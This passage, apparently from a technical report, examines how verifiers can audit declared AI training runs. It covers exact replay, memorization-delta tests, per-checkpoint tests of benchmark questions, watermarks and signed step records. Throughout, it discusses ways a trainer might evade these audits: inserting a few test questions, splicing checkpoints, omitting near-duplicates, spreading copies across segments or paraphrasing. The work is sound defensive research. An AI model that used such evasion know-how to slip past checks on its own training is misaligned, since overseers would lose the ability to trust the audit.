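| Llama with 1 billion weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| DistilBERT with 66 million weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
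| DistilBERT with 66 million weights, training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| Llama with 8 billion weights, light fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The trainer has to accept this slowdown for the whole run, because a replay with RepOps matches the record exactly only if the trainer used RepOps too. Replaying 1% of a run takes the verifier little computation, but making that replay exact could add two thirds to the trainer's computing bill. Arun and colleagues consider the slowdown moderate compared with cryptographic proofs of correct computation, which take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. In principle, such proofs could cover every training step and remove the need for sampling.

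Both methods are also far from handling the largest models. RepOps currently works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Developers train large models on many GPUs, which would also have to combine their results in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues believe the same principle could solve this but leave it to future work. Srivastava and colleagues also leave it to future work for their own method.

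The newer system by Liu and Sharma supports training across several GPUs. Replaying random steps and recording a short fingerprint of the weights at every step made training take at most 1.19 times as long for a model with 2 billion weights. Under the system's formal guarantee, a step is invalid unless it exactly matches the declared one.

#### What exact replay changes

With exact replay, each side can hash its weights and compare the hashes, so the verifier no longer needs to compare billions of weights. Arun and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and the optimizer's stored values for a model with 1 billion weights.

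A mismatch can occur even if the trainer is honest, for example because the trainer recorded the wrong software version or a chip made an error. The verifier should therefore repeat the replay and find the first step that differs before accusing anyone. A mismatch shows that the declared batch did not produce the recorded weights, but it doesn't identify the missing text. The trainer then has to explain what produced them.

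Exact replay is also as sensitive over long segments as over single steps, because one altered step will almost certainly change the segment's final weights. Segment length then affects only storage and the chance that a spot-check includes an altered step.

In either case, b is close to 1, so ten questions in a replayed step are about as easy to detect as ten million tokens. The detection probability for the whole audit is then about equal to the chance of a hit.

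## What memorization tests on the declared data can show

Exact replay can expose a single undeclared question, but only in the parts of the run that the verifier replays. The protocol of Choi and colleagues also includes low-compute tests that cover every segment, and a verifier might hope to use them to find insertions in the rest of the run. These tests rely on the fact that, for a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar texts it has never seen.

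### A temporary advantage

Choi and colleagues observed this effect in their GPT-2 run by computing the average loss on each segment's texts at different checkpoints. Relative to held-out text, the loss on each segment's texts was lowest at the checkpoint right after that segment, and the difference then gradually faded. The pattern also appeared when they trained on the data twice, in a different order each time. It disappeared when they grouped the texts in a random order that the run had not followed. The effect therefore depends on when the model saw the texts rather than on which texts they are.

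To measure the effect, let d be a text and W a checkpoint. Then

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts at W − loss on d at W.

A positive value means that the model predicts d better than it predicts the average held-out text. But some texts are harder to predict than others, so a difficult text can have negative memorization even if the model has trained on it. The memorization delta deals with this by comparing the same text at two checkpoints:

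memorization delta(d, i) = memorization(d, Wᵢ) − memorization(d, Wᵢ₋₁),

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints before and after segment i.

For example, suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28 during a segment, while the loss on a technical article in that segment falls from 3.40 to 3.33. The article's memorization rises from −0.10 to −0.05, so its memorization delta is 0.05. The article's loss is still higher than the held-out average, but it fell by 0.05 more than the model's general progress would explain. A held-out article could show the same improvement by chance, so the tests compare many texts at once.

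Bordt and Pawelczyk found similar traces of recent training when they followed three batches through a training run. The model's predictions on each batch improved sharply right after it trained on that batch, and much of the improvement later disappeared.

A faint trace can last much longer. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) sought a way for developers to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. They took up to a million short passages from a model's training data and measured the correlation between how well the model predicted each passage and how late in training the passage appeared. The correlations were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, and individual passages were very noisy, but with enough passages the result was far too strong to be chance. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model still showed a trace of the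 order in which it saw the data on its first pass, even after training on another 544 billion tokens.

*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) appears to disagree. It evaluated a larger version of GPT-2 on samples from its training data, in the order the model had seen them, and found about the same performance on early and late texts. It measured performance with perplexity, which grows exponentially with the loss and which the paper suggests may fail to capture the forgetting. It also compared different texts at one checkpoint, so differences in difficulty could easily hide a small effect. The memorization delta is less vulnerable to this because each text serves as its own baseline.

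### Testing the declared order

Choi and colleagues first use the delta to check whether the trainer used the declared texts at the declared time. For segment i, the verifier takes a random sample of texts from the whole run, computes their memorization deltas over that segment, and finds the median, z. The verifier then draws n texts declared for segment i and counts how many have a delta above z.

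If the declared order is false, the texts listed for segment i are no different from other training texts. Each has a 50% chance of landing above the median, so the number that do behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. If the order is true, noticeably more than half should land above the median. The p-value is the chance of getting at least the observed count from coin tosses. With 100 texts, the chance of 60 or more is 2.8%. With 1,000 texts, the chance of 600 or more is below one in a billion.

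A small sample is enough because most texts in a segment gain a little, rather than a few texts gaining a lot. If each training text in the GPT-2 run is 1,024 tokens long, a segment contains 480,000 texts and a 1% sample contains 4,800. Finding 52% of those 4,800 texts above the median would be fairly strong evidence, since a share that high would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The verifier can also pool the counts from all segments and draw fewer texts from each.

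This kind of test is good at exposing transcripts that are wrong on a large scale. One such error, apparently an honest mistake, involved Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. According to the documentation, one model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. Without replaying any training, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its predictions instead matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

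The memorization pattern can also expose forged checkpoints. A trainer who splices two runs together might hide the jump in the weights by inserting weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side. Training on the declared texts didn't produce those averages, so the texts declared for these segments don't stand out at the checkpoints that follow them. Choi and colleagues made such forgeries with GPT-2 and a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, and both failed the test. If the trainer leaves the jump in place, the verifier can check for memorization of texts from earlier segments. In a simulated splice of two GPT-2 runs, the lingering advantage on texts from before the splice ended abruptly at the splice.

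### How much declared data the trainer can have left out

The second test limits data subtraction, where the trainer declares texts but doesn't train on them. It looks for declared texts on which the model improved unusually little.

The verifier first computes the memorization deltas of held-out texts over the segment and finds the range that contains the lowest fraction q of them, for example the lowest tenth. Let F(declared) be the share of the segment's declared texts with deltas in that range, and F(held-out) the same share for held-out texts, which is about q by construction. A declared text that the trainer used should rarely have a delta that low.

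Now suppose that the trainer left out a fraction κ of the declared texts, chosen at random. To the model, these are simply unseen texts, so they land in the low range as often as held-out texts do. Let t be the share of the remaining texts, those the trainer did use, that also land there. Then

F(declared) = κ × F(held-out) + (1 − κ) × t.

The last term can't be negative, so F(declared) is at least κ × F(held-out). Dividing both sides by F(held-out) gives the bound:

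κ ≤ F(declared) / F(held-out).

Suppose q is 10% and t is 0.5%. If the trainer used every declared text, the ratio is 0.5/10, or 0.05, so the verifier can conclude that at most about 5% of the texts are missing. If the trainer left out half, 5.25% of the declared texts land in the low range and the ratio is 0.525. If the trainer left out 5%, the ratio is about 0.10.

A low ratio is reassuring, but a high one doesn't prove that anything is missing, because the ratio can also be high if the model memorizes weakly. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to replay the segment.

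The bound is also less strict than it appears from the formula. In the published version of their paper, Choi and colleagues note that omitted texts may land in the low range slightly less often than held-out texts do. If t is close to zero, the ratio can then fall below the true omitted fraction, as it did in their results. A trainer could try to cause this by omitting only texts that have near-copies elsewhere in the segment, since the model would probably improve on them anyway.

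In the GPT-2 run, the researchers left 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared texts out of training and computed the ratio from a 1% sample, repeating this with 20 random seeds. The ratio consistently separated honest segments from those with missing data, including when 5% of the texts were missing. When 50% were missing, the deltas formed two humps, one for the texts the model had trained on and one for the omitted texts.

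They also computed the ratio for three Pythia models:

| Model | Weights | Effect of recent training | Bound when no data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | Fades late in training | Loose |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Visible | Tight |
| Pythia | 410 million | Clearer than at 70 million | Tight |
| Pythia | 1 billion | Clear up to the last checkpoints | Tight |

For the largest Pythia model, the ratio was still only about 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. The verifier therefore doesn't need closely spaced checkpoints for this test, although the bound loosens as the intervals grow. A 1% sample was generally enough to see the memorization effect, and 0.1% was sometimes enough, especially in the larger models.

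### When the trace is faint

Choi and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with model size, which would help verifiers of large models. But how long each model trained relative to its size may explain part of the difference. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per weight for the smallest model in the table and 300 for the largest.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) provides evidence for this explanation. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, then measured each finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order it had seen them. The loss dipped on the batches the model had retained best. Models of different sizes had dips of similar depth when trained on the same number of tokens per weight, and more tokens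 per weight made the dip shallower.

These measurements come from finished models, whereas the protocol compares neighbouring checkpoints, so the results may not carry over exactly. If they do, the most relevant number is training tokens per weight. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 210 tokens per weight, which is closer to the ratio for the large Pythia model, where the tests worked well, than to the ratio for the small one.

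The learning rate also affects how clear the trace is. Earlier, the surviving share w described how much of an update remains after later steps have shrunk it. Bergsma and colleagues use a coefficient for how much each update contributes to the final weights:

contribution of step i = γᵢ × λ × w,

where γᵢ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the weight decay setting. Late updates have a high surviving share because few steps follow them, but many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so each late update is small to begin with. In models whose learning rate fell steadily to zero, the advantage on recent batches disappeared again at the very end. When the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the models retained the batches after the cut less well than those just before it.

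A verifier should therefore expect weak results in the last segments of some honest runs, and can't treat a weak result there as proof of forgery. This is a problem because a developer may also be tempted to insert test questions late in training, although the best time may be shortly before the learning rate becomes very small.

### Why added texts go unnoticed

Both tests measure whether the declared texts left a trace in the weights, and adding ten test questions does not remove that trace. The declared texts still fall above the median more than half the time, the omitted fraction κ is still zero, and the bound remains low.

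Choi and colleagues confirmed this in their GPT-2 experiment with added data. They ran the memorization test on a 1% sample of the declared texts and saw no difference between the honest and altered segments, even when the altered segments included 50% more web text. Replay did detect this addition, which was nearly 500,000 times as long as ten test questions.

Even half a segment of extra text didn't weaken the model's memorization of the surrounding declared texts enough for the test to detect. It was reasonable to expect at least a small difference, since training on other text makes a model forget, but ten questions would have a far smaller effect than half a segment.

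As designed, the memorization tests do not make up for limited replay. If the trainer adds a few questions and omits nothing, the tests do not change the chance of detection, which still depends on the replay share p and the sensitivity b.

If memorization tests find no sign of invented checkpoints or of declared data that the trainer never used in any segment, the verifier can use more of its replay budget to look for additions. Without the tests, it would also have to use replay to check for those two problems.

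### Replacing a few declared texts

A trainer who replaces declared text with test questions leaves some of the declared data out of training, and Choi and colleagues expect the subtraction test to detect this. That is plausible when the trainer replaces a large share of a segment. When the trainer inserts only a few questions, the missing share is far too small for the test to detect.

Ten questions of 50 tokens each take up about half of one 1,024-token training text, so the trainer has to drop at most one of the 480,000 declared texts in a GPT-2 segment to fit them in.

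The table below estimates how such replacements would affect the subtraction test. It assumes a 1% sample and the same values as the example above, so 10% of omitted texts and 0.5% of used texts land in the low range. In an honest segment, about 24 of the 4,800 sampled texts would land there, typically varying by about 5 between samples.

| What replaces declared text in one segment | Declared texts lost | Share of the segment | Expected rise in the count of 24 |
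|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, one copy each | 1 | 0.0002% | 0.001 |
| 5 questions, 144 copies each | 36 | 0.0075% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 questions, one copy each | 489 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| The smallest omission tested on GPT-2 | 24,000 | 5% | 23 |

The 5% omission roughly doubles the count, which explains why it was detectable. Replacing declared text with an entire benchmark of 10,000 questions raises the count by half a text, far less than the normal variation between samples. To raise the count by twice that variation, the trainer would have to leave out about 10,000 texts, or 2% of the segment, which would make room for roughly 200,000 questions.

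Testing every declared text instead of a sample would not help either. About 2,400 of the texts that the trainer did use would then fall in the low range, while the one missing text would have only a 10% chance of falling there too.

The verifier could not learn much from finding the missing text anyway, because it wouldn't show what the trainer used instead. It would be more direct to compute the memorization delta of the suspected replacements. The verifier can do this for any text it has, including the questions in a public benchmark.

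## Testing the benchmark items themselves at each checkpoint

Choi and colleagues explain that memorization tests miss added data because the verifier "does not know and cannot test" the added texts. This is true of most data that a trainer might hide, such as pirated books or private messages, but the verifier can download a public benchmark and test every question the trainer might have inserted.

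### How the test works

For each segment, the verifier computes each benchmark question's memorization delta, which is the drop in the question's loss minus the average drop on held-out texts. The held-out texts should be questions in the same format, since a model may improve faster at multiple-choice questions than at ordinary prose. A delta far above the usual range suggests that the question was inserted in that segment.

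Testing the benchmark items at every checkpoint takes very little compute. A run like Pythia's, with 143,000 steps and a checkpoint every 1,000, has 144 checkpoints including the starting weights. Computing the loss on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond at each checkpoint, at 50 tokens per question, means running the model on 1.4 million tokens. That takes less than a quarter of the compute of a single Pythia training step.

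There seems to be no published work that runs this test on individual benchmark questions, so we have to infer its power from related research. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, came closest. They borrowed a method called difference-in-differences from economists, who might use it to compare the change in wages in a region that passed a law with the change in a region that didn't. For language models, the formula is

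memorization = average change for trained texts − average change for held-out texts,

where both changes are in log probability and start from the checkpoint just before training on the texts. This is the memorization delta averaged over a group. Lesci and colleagues applied it to 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones across the Pythia checkpoints, with a correction for the large number of comparisons. But they knew when the model had seen each text, and they make claims only about groups of texts. For a single text, nobody can observe how the loss would have changed without training on it.

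*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) also tracks a contamination score across checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it scores whole datasets. Scores for datasets in the training data rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed largely stable until step 477,000. Because the score settles within about the first 2% of training, it is unlikely to show when a trainer inserted five questions.

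### 28,314 comparisons

With 198 questions and 143 segments, the verifier makes 28,314 comparisons. If the verifier flagged every delta in the top 5% of the normal range, an honest run would produce about 1,400 flags.

To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole run to 5%, the verifier can divide 5% by 28,314. If the deltas of questions the trainer did not use follow a bell curve, the verifier then flags a question only when its delta is at least about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. If training on a question raises its delta by one standard deviation, chance variation has to add the other 3.6, which happens about once in 7,000 tries.

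Alternatively, the verifier can average the deltas of all 198 questions in each segment. This leaves only 143 comparisons, so the threshold falls to 3.4 standard deviations of the average. That standard deviation is also about 14 times smaller (the square root of 198) than a single delta's. The table compares the two approaches using illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. It assumes that the deltas vary independently and that the trainer inserts all the questions in the same segment.

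| Jump in each inserted question, in standard deviations | Chance of flagging a given inserted question | At least one of five | Average of all 198, five inserted | Average of all 198, all inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.014% | 0.07% | 0.12% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 26% | 78% | 2.4% | almost 100% |
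| 5 | 64% | 99% | 5% | almost 100% |

Averaging makes it easy to detect a trainer who inserts the whole benchmark, even if each question improves only slightly. It hardly helps if the trainer inserts only five questions, because the other 193 dilute them. Detecting so few questions depends almost entirely on how much each one improves.

The threshold of 4.6 also assumes that the deltas follow a bell curve even at its far end, where real data often deviate from it. If unusually large deltas are more common than the curve predicts, the verifier needs a higher threshold. The verifier can check how common they are by running the same test on many held-out questions.

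### How far a question is likely to jump

Most of the evidence on single texts comes from membership inference on finished models. Researchers usually report its success as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 50% for guessing.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the method under close to the best possible conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each model they tested, they used 128 comparison models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of texts. They then checked whether the tested model's loss on a text was more like that of the comparison models that had trained on it or of those that hadn't. Even so, the AUC never reached 70% for models of 10 million to 1 billion weights that had made one pass through a Chinchilla-optimal amount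 of data, and it was 55.3% for the largest. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC of a 140-million-weight model to 79.7%.

The test's verdicts on individual texts were unreliable, and many could flip when the researchers changed the random seed that set the order of the data. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training texts for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were. That is better than the 500 expected by chance, but an auditor who relied on the ranking would have wrongly flagged the other 287.

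Results for benchmark questions are similar. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models that Oren and colleagues deliberately contaminated in 2023 with one copy of one benchmark and two copies of another. A simple loss test had AUCs of 48.0% and 49.9%, no better than guessing.

*Hubble* shows how this changes with repetition. It tested the model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens on MMLU questions inserted into its training data a known number of times. To convert the AUCs into the units of the previous table, we assume that the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width. Then AUC = Φ(jump/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

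| Copies of each question | AUC of the loss test | Equivalent jump | AUC of a more refined test | Equivalent jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 0.1 | 58.0% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 62.8% | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 85.7% | 1.5 | 94.3% | 2.2 |
| 64 | 100% | over 4.6 | 99.4% | 3.6 |

Assuming a jump of one standard deviation seems optimistic for a question inserted only once. With 64 copies of each question, the loss test would flag most of the inserted questions even at the strict threshold.

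The verifier of a training run has two advantages over these tests. The memorization delta compares each question with itself, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the verifier can test the model before it forgets. In *Hubble*, intermediate checkpoints showed memory of texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, but the finished model did not. Later training can weaken such signals in general, which is one reason Wang and colleagues, in their work on reasoning models, urge developers to release more intermediate checkpoints.

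Benchmark questions, however, are harder to test because they are short. Choi and colleagues found that their bound on omitted data was about 0.05 for honest segments of the largest Pythia model. If they calculated it from the lowest tenth of held-out texts, that bound corresponds to a jump of about 1.3 standard deviations. But those texts were about 2,000 tokens long, and random variation cancels out less in a shorter text. If the variation is independent from token to token, a 50-token question has about 6.4 times as much of it, which would reduce the jump to about 0.2 standard deviations. That is in line with the figures for one copy in the table. Hayes and colleagues also found that the texts most vulnerable to membership inference were often longer.

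#### More copies and closer checkpoints

Repetition helps the verifier most if the copies fall in the same segment. In the *Hubble* figures, the drop in loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 16. A trainer can spread the copies out so that no segment shows a large drop. But the questions will raise the final score only if the model retains them, and their loss should then gradually fall below that of comparable questions over many segments. The verifier can look for this gradual fall by comparing checkpoints that are further apart.

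The test is most likely to miss insertions that barely affect the benchmark score. One copy of five questions in a long pretraining run would probably go undetected, but it would also add almost nothing to the score. Enough copies to make the model answer correctly should be much easier to detect, especially since training on test items lowers the loss on them before it raises the score.

More frequent checkpoints help because a single exposure has its greatest effect almost immediately. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints, inserted short passages about invented people and places, and measured the models after every step. The log probability of the inserted facts rose immediately, peaked within a few dozen steps, and then declined. The first exposure produced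 the largest rise, so four copies of a passage may have less than four times the immediate effect of one.

With a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 1,000, the verifier makes 100 times as many comparisons, but the detection threshold rises only from 4.6 to 5.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation also shrinks, because the loss on an unused question has less time to drift between checkpoints. If the loss drifts like a random walk, its standard deviation over 10 steps is a tenth of that over 1,000. A jump of one standard deviation at the wider spacing would then be ten at the closer spacing, and the verifier would almost certainly detect it. A jump of 0.2 at the wider spacing would be two, plus whatever part of the jump the model would have forgotten by the next widely spaced checkpoint.

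Few trainers save checkpoints that often, but the verifier can ask the trainer to retrain a segment and save more of them. The extra checkpoints do little to help replay find an insertion, but they help the candidate-item test, because a trainer who adds the questions again will reproduce the jump in finer detail.

### When declared text explains the jump

A large jump doesn't prove that the trainer inserted the question. Suppose a benchmark asks which enzyme copies DNA, and the declared data for one segment include several encyclopedia articles about DNA replication. The loss on that question will fall even if the model never trained on the question itself.

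Chang and colleagues measured this kind of spillover by testing paraphrases and statements that combined facts from several sentences, along with the exact sentences in their inserted passages. The log probability of all three rose right after the model trained on a passage, most for exact sentences and least for the combinations. When they showed the model a differently worded version of the passage each time, exact sentences had almost no advantage over paraphrases.

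The verifier should therefore search the declared segment for text on the same subject whenever the loss on a question drops sharply. It would also help if each question had an unpublished counterpart that tested the same fact in the same style but with different wording. Training on articles about DNA replication, for example, should lower the loss on both versions of a question about it. Training on the published question should lower its loss more than its counterpart's. The counterpart's loss will also fall somewhat, so the difference between the two drops will be smaller than the published question's full drop.

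Better still, a benchmark's creators could write twice as many questions as they need and publish a random half. If the halves differ only by chance, the published half will improve more than it would in 99.9% of random splits only 0.1% of the time. This gives an exact false-alarm rate without assuming a bell curve, but the test uses averages, so it has the same weakness against five inserted questions.

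Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that comparing a text with an unpublished twin is flawed because publishing a text changes what other people write. In their example, J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" far more likely than "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia discusses the published books. Similarly, people may quote a published benchmark question in blog posts and forum answers, but nobody quotes its twin. A verifier can look for those posts in the declared sequence, which someone with only the finished model cannot do.

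It is also worth checking how large a jump the test could detect in the given run. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates membership inference on Pythia and OLMo models using the fact that training texts from before and after a checkpoint come from the same distribution. A verifier could cut passages as short as a benchmark question from the declared texts on either side of a checkpoint and measure how much more the loss falls on the passages the model has just seen.

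*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* suggests a more direct calibration, in which the developer deliberately trains on some known test items. These items show how strongly this particular model memorizes, which helps calibrate predictions for the others. For a spot-check, the trainer could agree to insert and declare a few hundred extra questions, with 1, 4 or 16 copies of each. If the test fails to detect the questions with 16 copies, a negative result for the rest of the benchmark is only weak evidence that those items weren't inserted.

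### A comparison model for one segment

Zhang and colleagues have a more basic objection to using membership inference as proof. An accuser has to show that the model would rarely behave as it does if it had not trained on the text. Formally, let x be the text, D₀ the training data without x, and f a model trained on D₀. Let T(f, x) be the test's score, and let S be the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The false-alarm rate is then

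Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], over repeated training of f on D₀.

The accuser could estimate it only by training the model many times without x. Zhang and colleagues consider this impossible for a commercial model, because outsiders don't know the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining would be far too expensive even if they did.

Testing the finished model on other texts that it has certainly not seen can't reliably show how often a low loss would lead to a false accusation. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models have a loss of 0 by luck, without having trained on it, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. Treating a low loss on that text as proof of training would accuse an innocent developer half the time, but a check on the other texts would suggest that this never happens.

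A training transcript removes much of this difficulty. The trainer has declared the data and the procedure, so the innocent explanation is a specific claim: these texts, in this order, turned one checkpoint into the next. By replaying the segment, the verifier trains the missing comparison model, starting from the recorded checkpoint rather than from random weights. They can then compare the loss on each benchmark question:

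unexplained improvement = loss at the replayed weights − loss at the recorded weights.

For example, suppose the loss on a question falls from 2.40 to 2.10 during a segment. If the replay also ends at about 2.10, the declared data caused the fall, and the trainer is cleared of suspicion for it. If the replay ends at 2.38, the declared data account for only 0.02 of the fall, and the remaining 0.28 needs another explanation.

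Choi and colleagues compare only the distance between the recorded and replayed weights, and there seems to be no published experiment that compares their losses on individual benchmark questions. This item-level comparison should be more sensitive to a few inserted questions, because it ignores most of the rounding noise. A small difference in weights changes the loss on a question only to the extent that it lies along that question's gradient, and most of the noise probably lies in other directions. If replay is exact, the verifier doesn't need the extra sensitivity, since any mismatch already exposes the trainer. But a mismatch alone doesn't identify the missing text, and the item-level comparison can show which benchmark questions the recorded weights predict suspiciously well.

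When replay is inexact, honest results vary. If the verifier replays the segment 19 times on the trainer's type of hardware, an honest recorded checkpoint has a 1 in 20 chance of having a lower loss than all 19 replays on a question chosen in advance. The chance is somewhat higher if the verifier chose the question because its recorded loss was low. Meeting the strict threshold for 28,314 comparisons using ranks alone would take more than 500,000 replays, so in practice the verifier also has to consider how far the recorded loss is below the replayed losses.

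This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection only for the segments that the verifier replays. If the trainer inserted the question before a replayed segment, its effect is already in the starting checkpoint and will carry over into the replay. A discrepancy also can't prove that the trainer used the question's exact wording, since a close paraphrase could have a similar effect. This matters less for a verifier than in a copyright case, because inserting either the question or a paraphrase makes the transcript false.

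#### Choosing segments by their jumps

The verifier can use the candidate-item test to choose which segments to replay, rather than to accuse anyone. The threshold can then be much lower, because a false alarm only uses some extra compute. Suppose the verifier replays every segment in which at least one of the 198 questions jumps by more than about 3.5 standard deviations. In an honest run, it would replay about 7 of the 143 segments, or 5% of the run, because of chance variation.

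Picking 5% of the segments at random has a 5% chance of including the one in which the trainer inserted five questions. By the same illustrative arithmetic as before, choosing the segments with the largest jumps in the memorization signal raises this chance to 8% if each inserted question jumps by one standard deviation, 34% if by two, and 86% if by three. The verifier still has to recognise the difference in the replay. But the jumps are needed only to choose which segments to replay, not as proof, so even a jump too small to support an accusation can be useful.

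### Question order, random markers and watermarks

Some tests have a known false-alarm rate without a comparison model because they check for a trace of something random. Oren and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If a model was trained on the file as published, its loss should be lower on the questions in that order than in a shuffled one. A model that was not trained on the file should show no such difference on average, provided that the order carries no meaning. The verifier computes the loss on the whole sequence in the published order and in, say, 999 random ones. If the verifier flags a model only when the published order has the lowest loss, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000.

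The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues gets its exact p-values in the same way, from the developer's random shuffling of the data. But it needs the training order, which the verifier doesn't have for undeclared questions.

A trainer can defeat the question-order test by shuffling the questions or scattering them through the data. The test also does not suit small insertions. Five questions have only 120 possible orders, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 1 time in 120. If 143 checkpoints are tested, most honest runs would be expected to produce at least one such result.

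Benchmark authors can also plant a random marker. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as one of the few sound ways to prove training use. The author picks a string at random from a large set, such as all nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the published text. To test a model, the author ranks all the strings in the set by their loss. If the model never saw the marker, each string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that the marker is among the k lowest is at most

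k / number of possible strings.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the marker must rank among the lowest 1%. It must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

Models don't easily memorize a random marker string. In 2024, Wei, Wang and Jia tested the finished version of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights, for random-looking hash codes that happened to be in its training data. They could reliably detect codes that occurred about 90 times or more. A checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a marker might reveal it after fewer copies. A marker mainly exposes accidental contamination, because a trainer who copies five questions on purpose can leave it out.

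A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the wording. A language model rewrites the benchmark questions, using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favouring the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a model that trains on the questions picks up a slight preference for green words in similar contexts. Because the key is chosen at random, it is possible to calculate how often an uncontaminated model would show that preference by chance.

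*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tested this with models of 1 billion weights, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. The researchers inserted watermarked versions of MMLU and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, varying the number of insertions. Without contamination, the p-value was about 0.5, as expected. The evidence of contamination grew stronger as the number of insertions and the resulting gain in accuracy increased. A verifier could run the same test at every checkpoint to see roughly when the preference appeared.

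However, detecting the watermark relies on many words across the benchmark, and five questions of 50 tokens each contain only about 250 tokens. A trainer could also paraphrase the questions before training on them, which would replace many of the green words. Benchmark creators also have to add the watermark before publication, so it can't protect benchmarks already in use.

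## Recording every training step and replaying a random sample

Replaying single steps rather than long segments requires the model's exact state at the start of each step, which includes the weights and, for AdamW, two running averages per weight. For a model with 2 billion weights, this state takes up about 24 gigabytes when all of these values are stored as 32-bit numbers. Saving it at every step of a 31,000-step run would take about 740 terabytes.

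Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), in *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning*, propose a random audit that relies on such saved states. Liu and Sharma use it as a baseline and describe it as resource-intensive for both trainer and verifier, because it copies full states out of the GPU so that randomly chosen steps can be replayed.

Training Witnesses replays steps during the run, so it needs to keep each training state only briefly. As a step begins, a recording program on the trainer's machines copies the optimizer's running averages to ordinary memory, then deletes them if the step isn't selected for replay. If the step is selected, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones.

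When copying at every step is too slow, the program can copy every N steps and replay from the last copy. Let γ be the cost of a copy, c the cost of replaying one step, and p the replay share. The average extra cost per step, not counting the replay of the drawn step itself, is

γ/N + ½ × c × p × (N − 1).

If p is 1% and a copy costs a tenth as much as a training step, copying every step adds 10% to the cost of training, while copying every four or five steps adds about 4%.

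### What the program writes down

The record of each step grows in a fixed order.

1. Before the step, the program records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the declared batch.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records a fingerprint of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The program hashes everything recorded so far, together with a number issued once for this run, and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1. If this is at most p, the program replays the step.
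4. In a replay, the program applies the declared update to the old state and the declared batch. It compares the resulting fingerprint and the full optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also picks one weight at random and writes both versions of it into the record.
5. The program signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and then discards the signing key.

A trainer who adds a question to a batch has therefore committed to the altered weights before finding out whether the program will replay the step. Without further protection, the trainer could try slightly different versions of the step until one was not chosen for replay. The discarded keys prevent this because each draw uses up a secret key that the trainer cannot see or reuse.

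The trainer could also try to hide the questions in the training code instead of the data. Liu and Sharma have the program extract the compiled update, sign it and measure its size, because code that contained a whole dataset could train the model without any declared data.

The verifier receives the chain of signed records, the starting state and the final weights. Without repeating any training, they check that the signatures are valid, that each step starts where the previous one ended, that the program made its draws correctly, and that the final weights belong to the chain.

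### The weight fingerprint

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, and a plain hash would change completely if another type of hardware rounded one weight differently. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each table of weights by a fixed table of random directions, Q, and record hashes of the much smaller result. Rounding can still change the result slightly, so they allow a small tolerance when comparing fingerprints.

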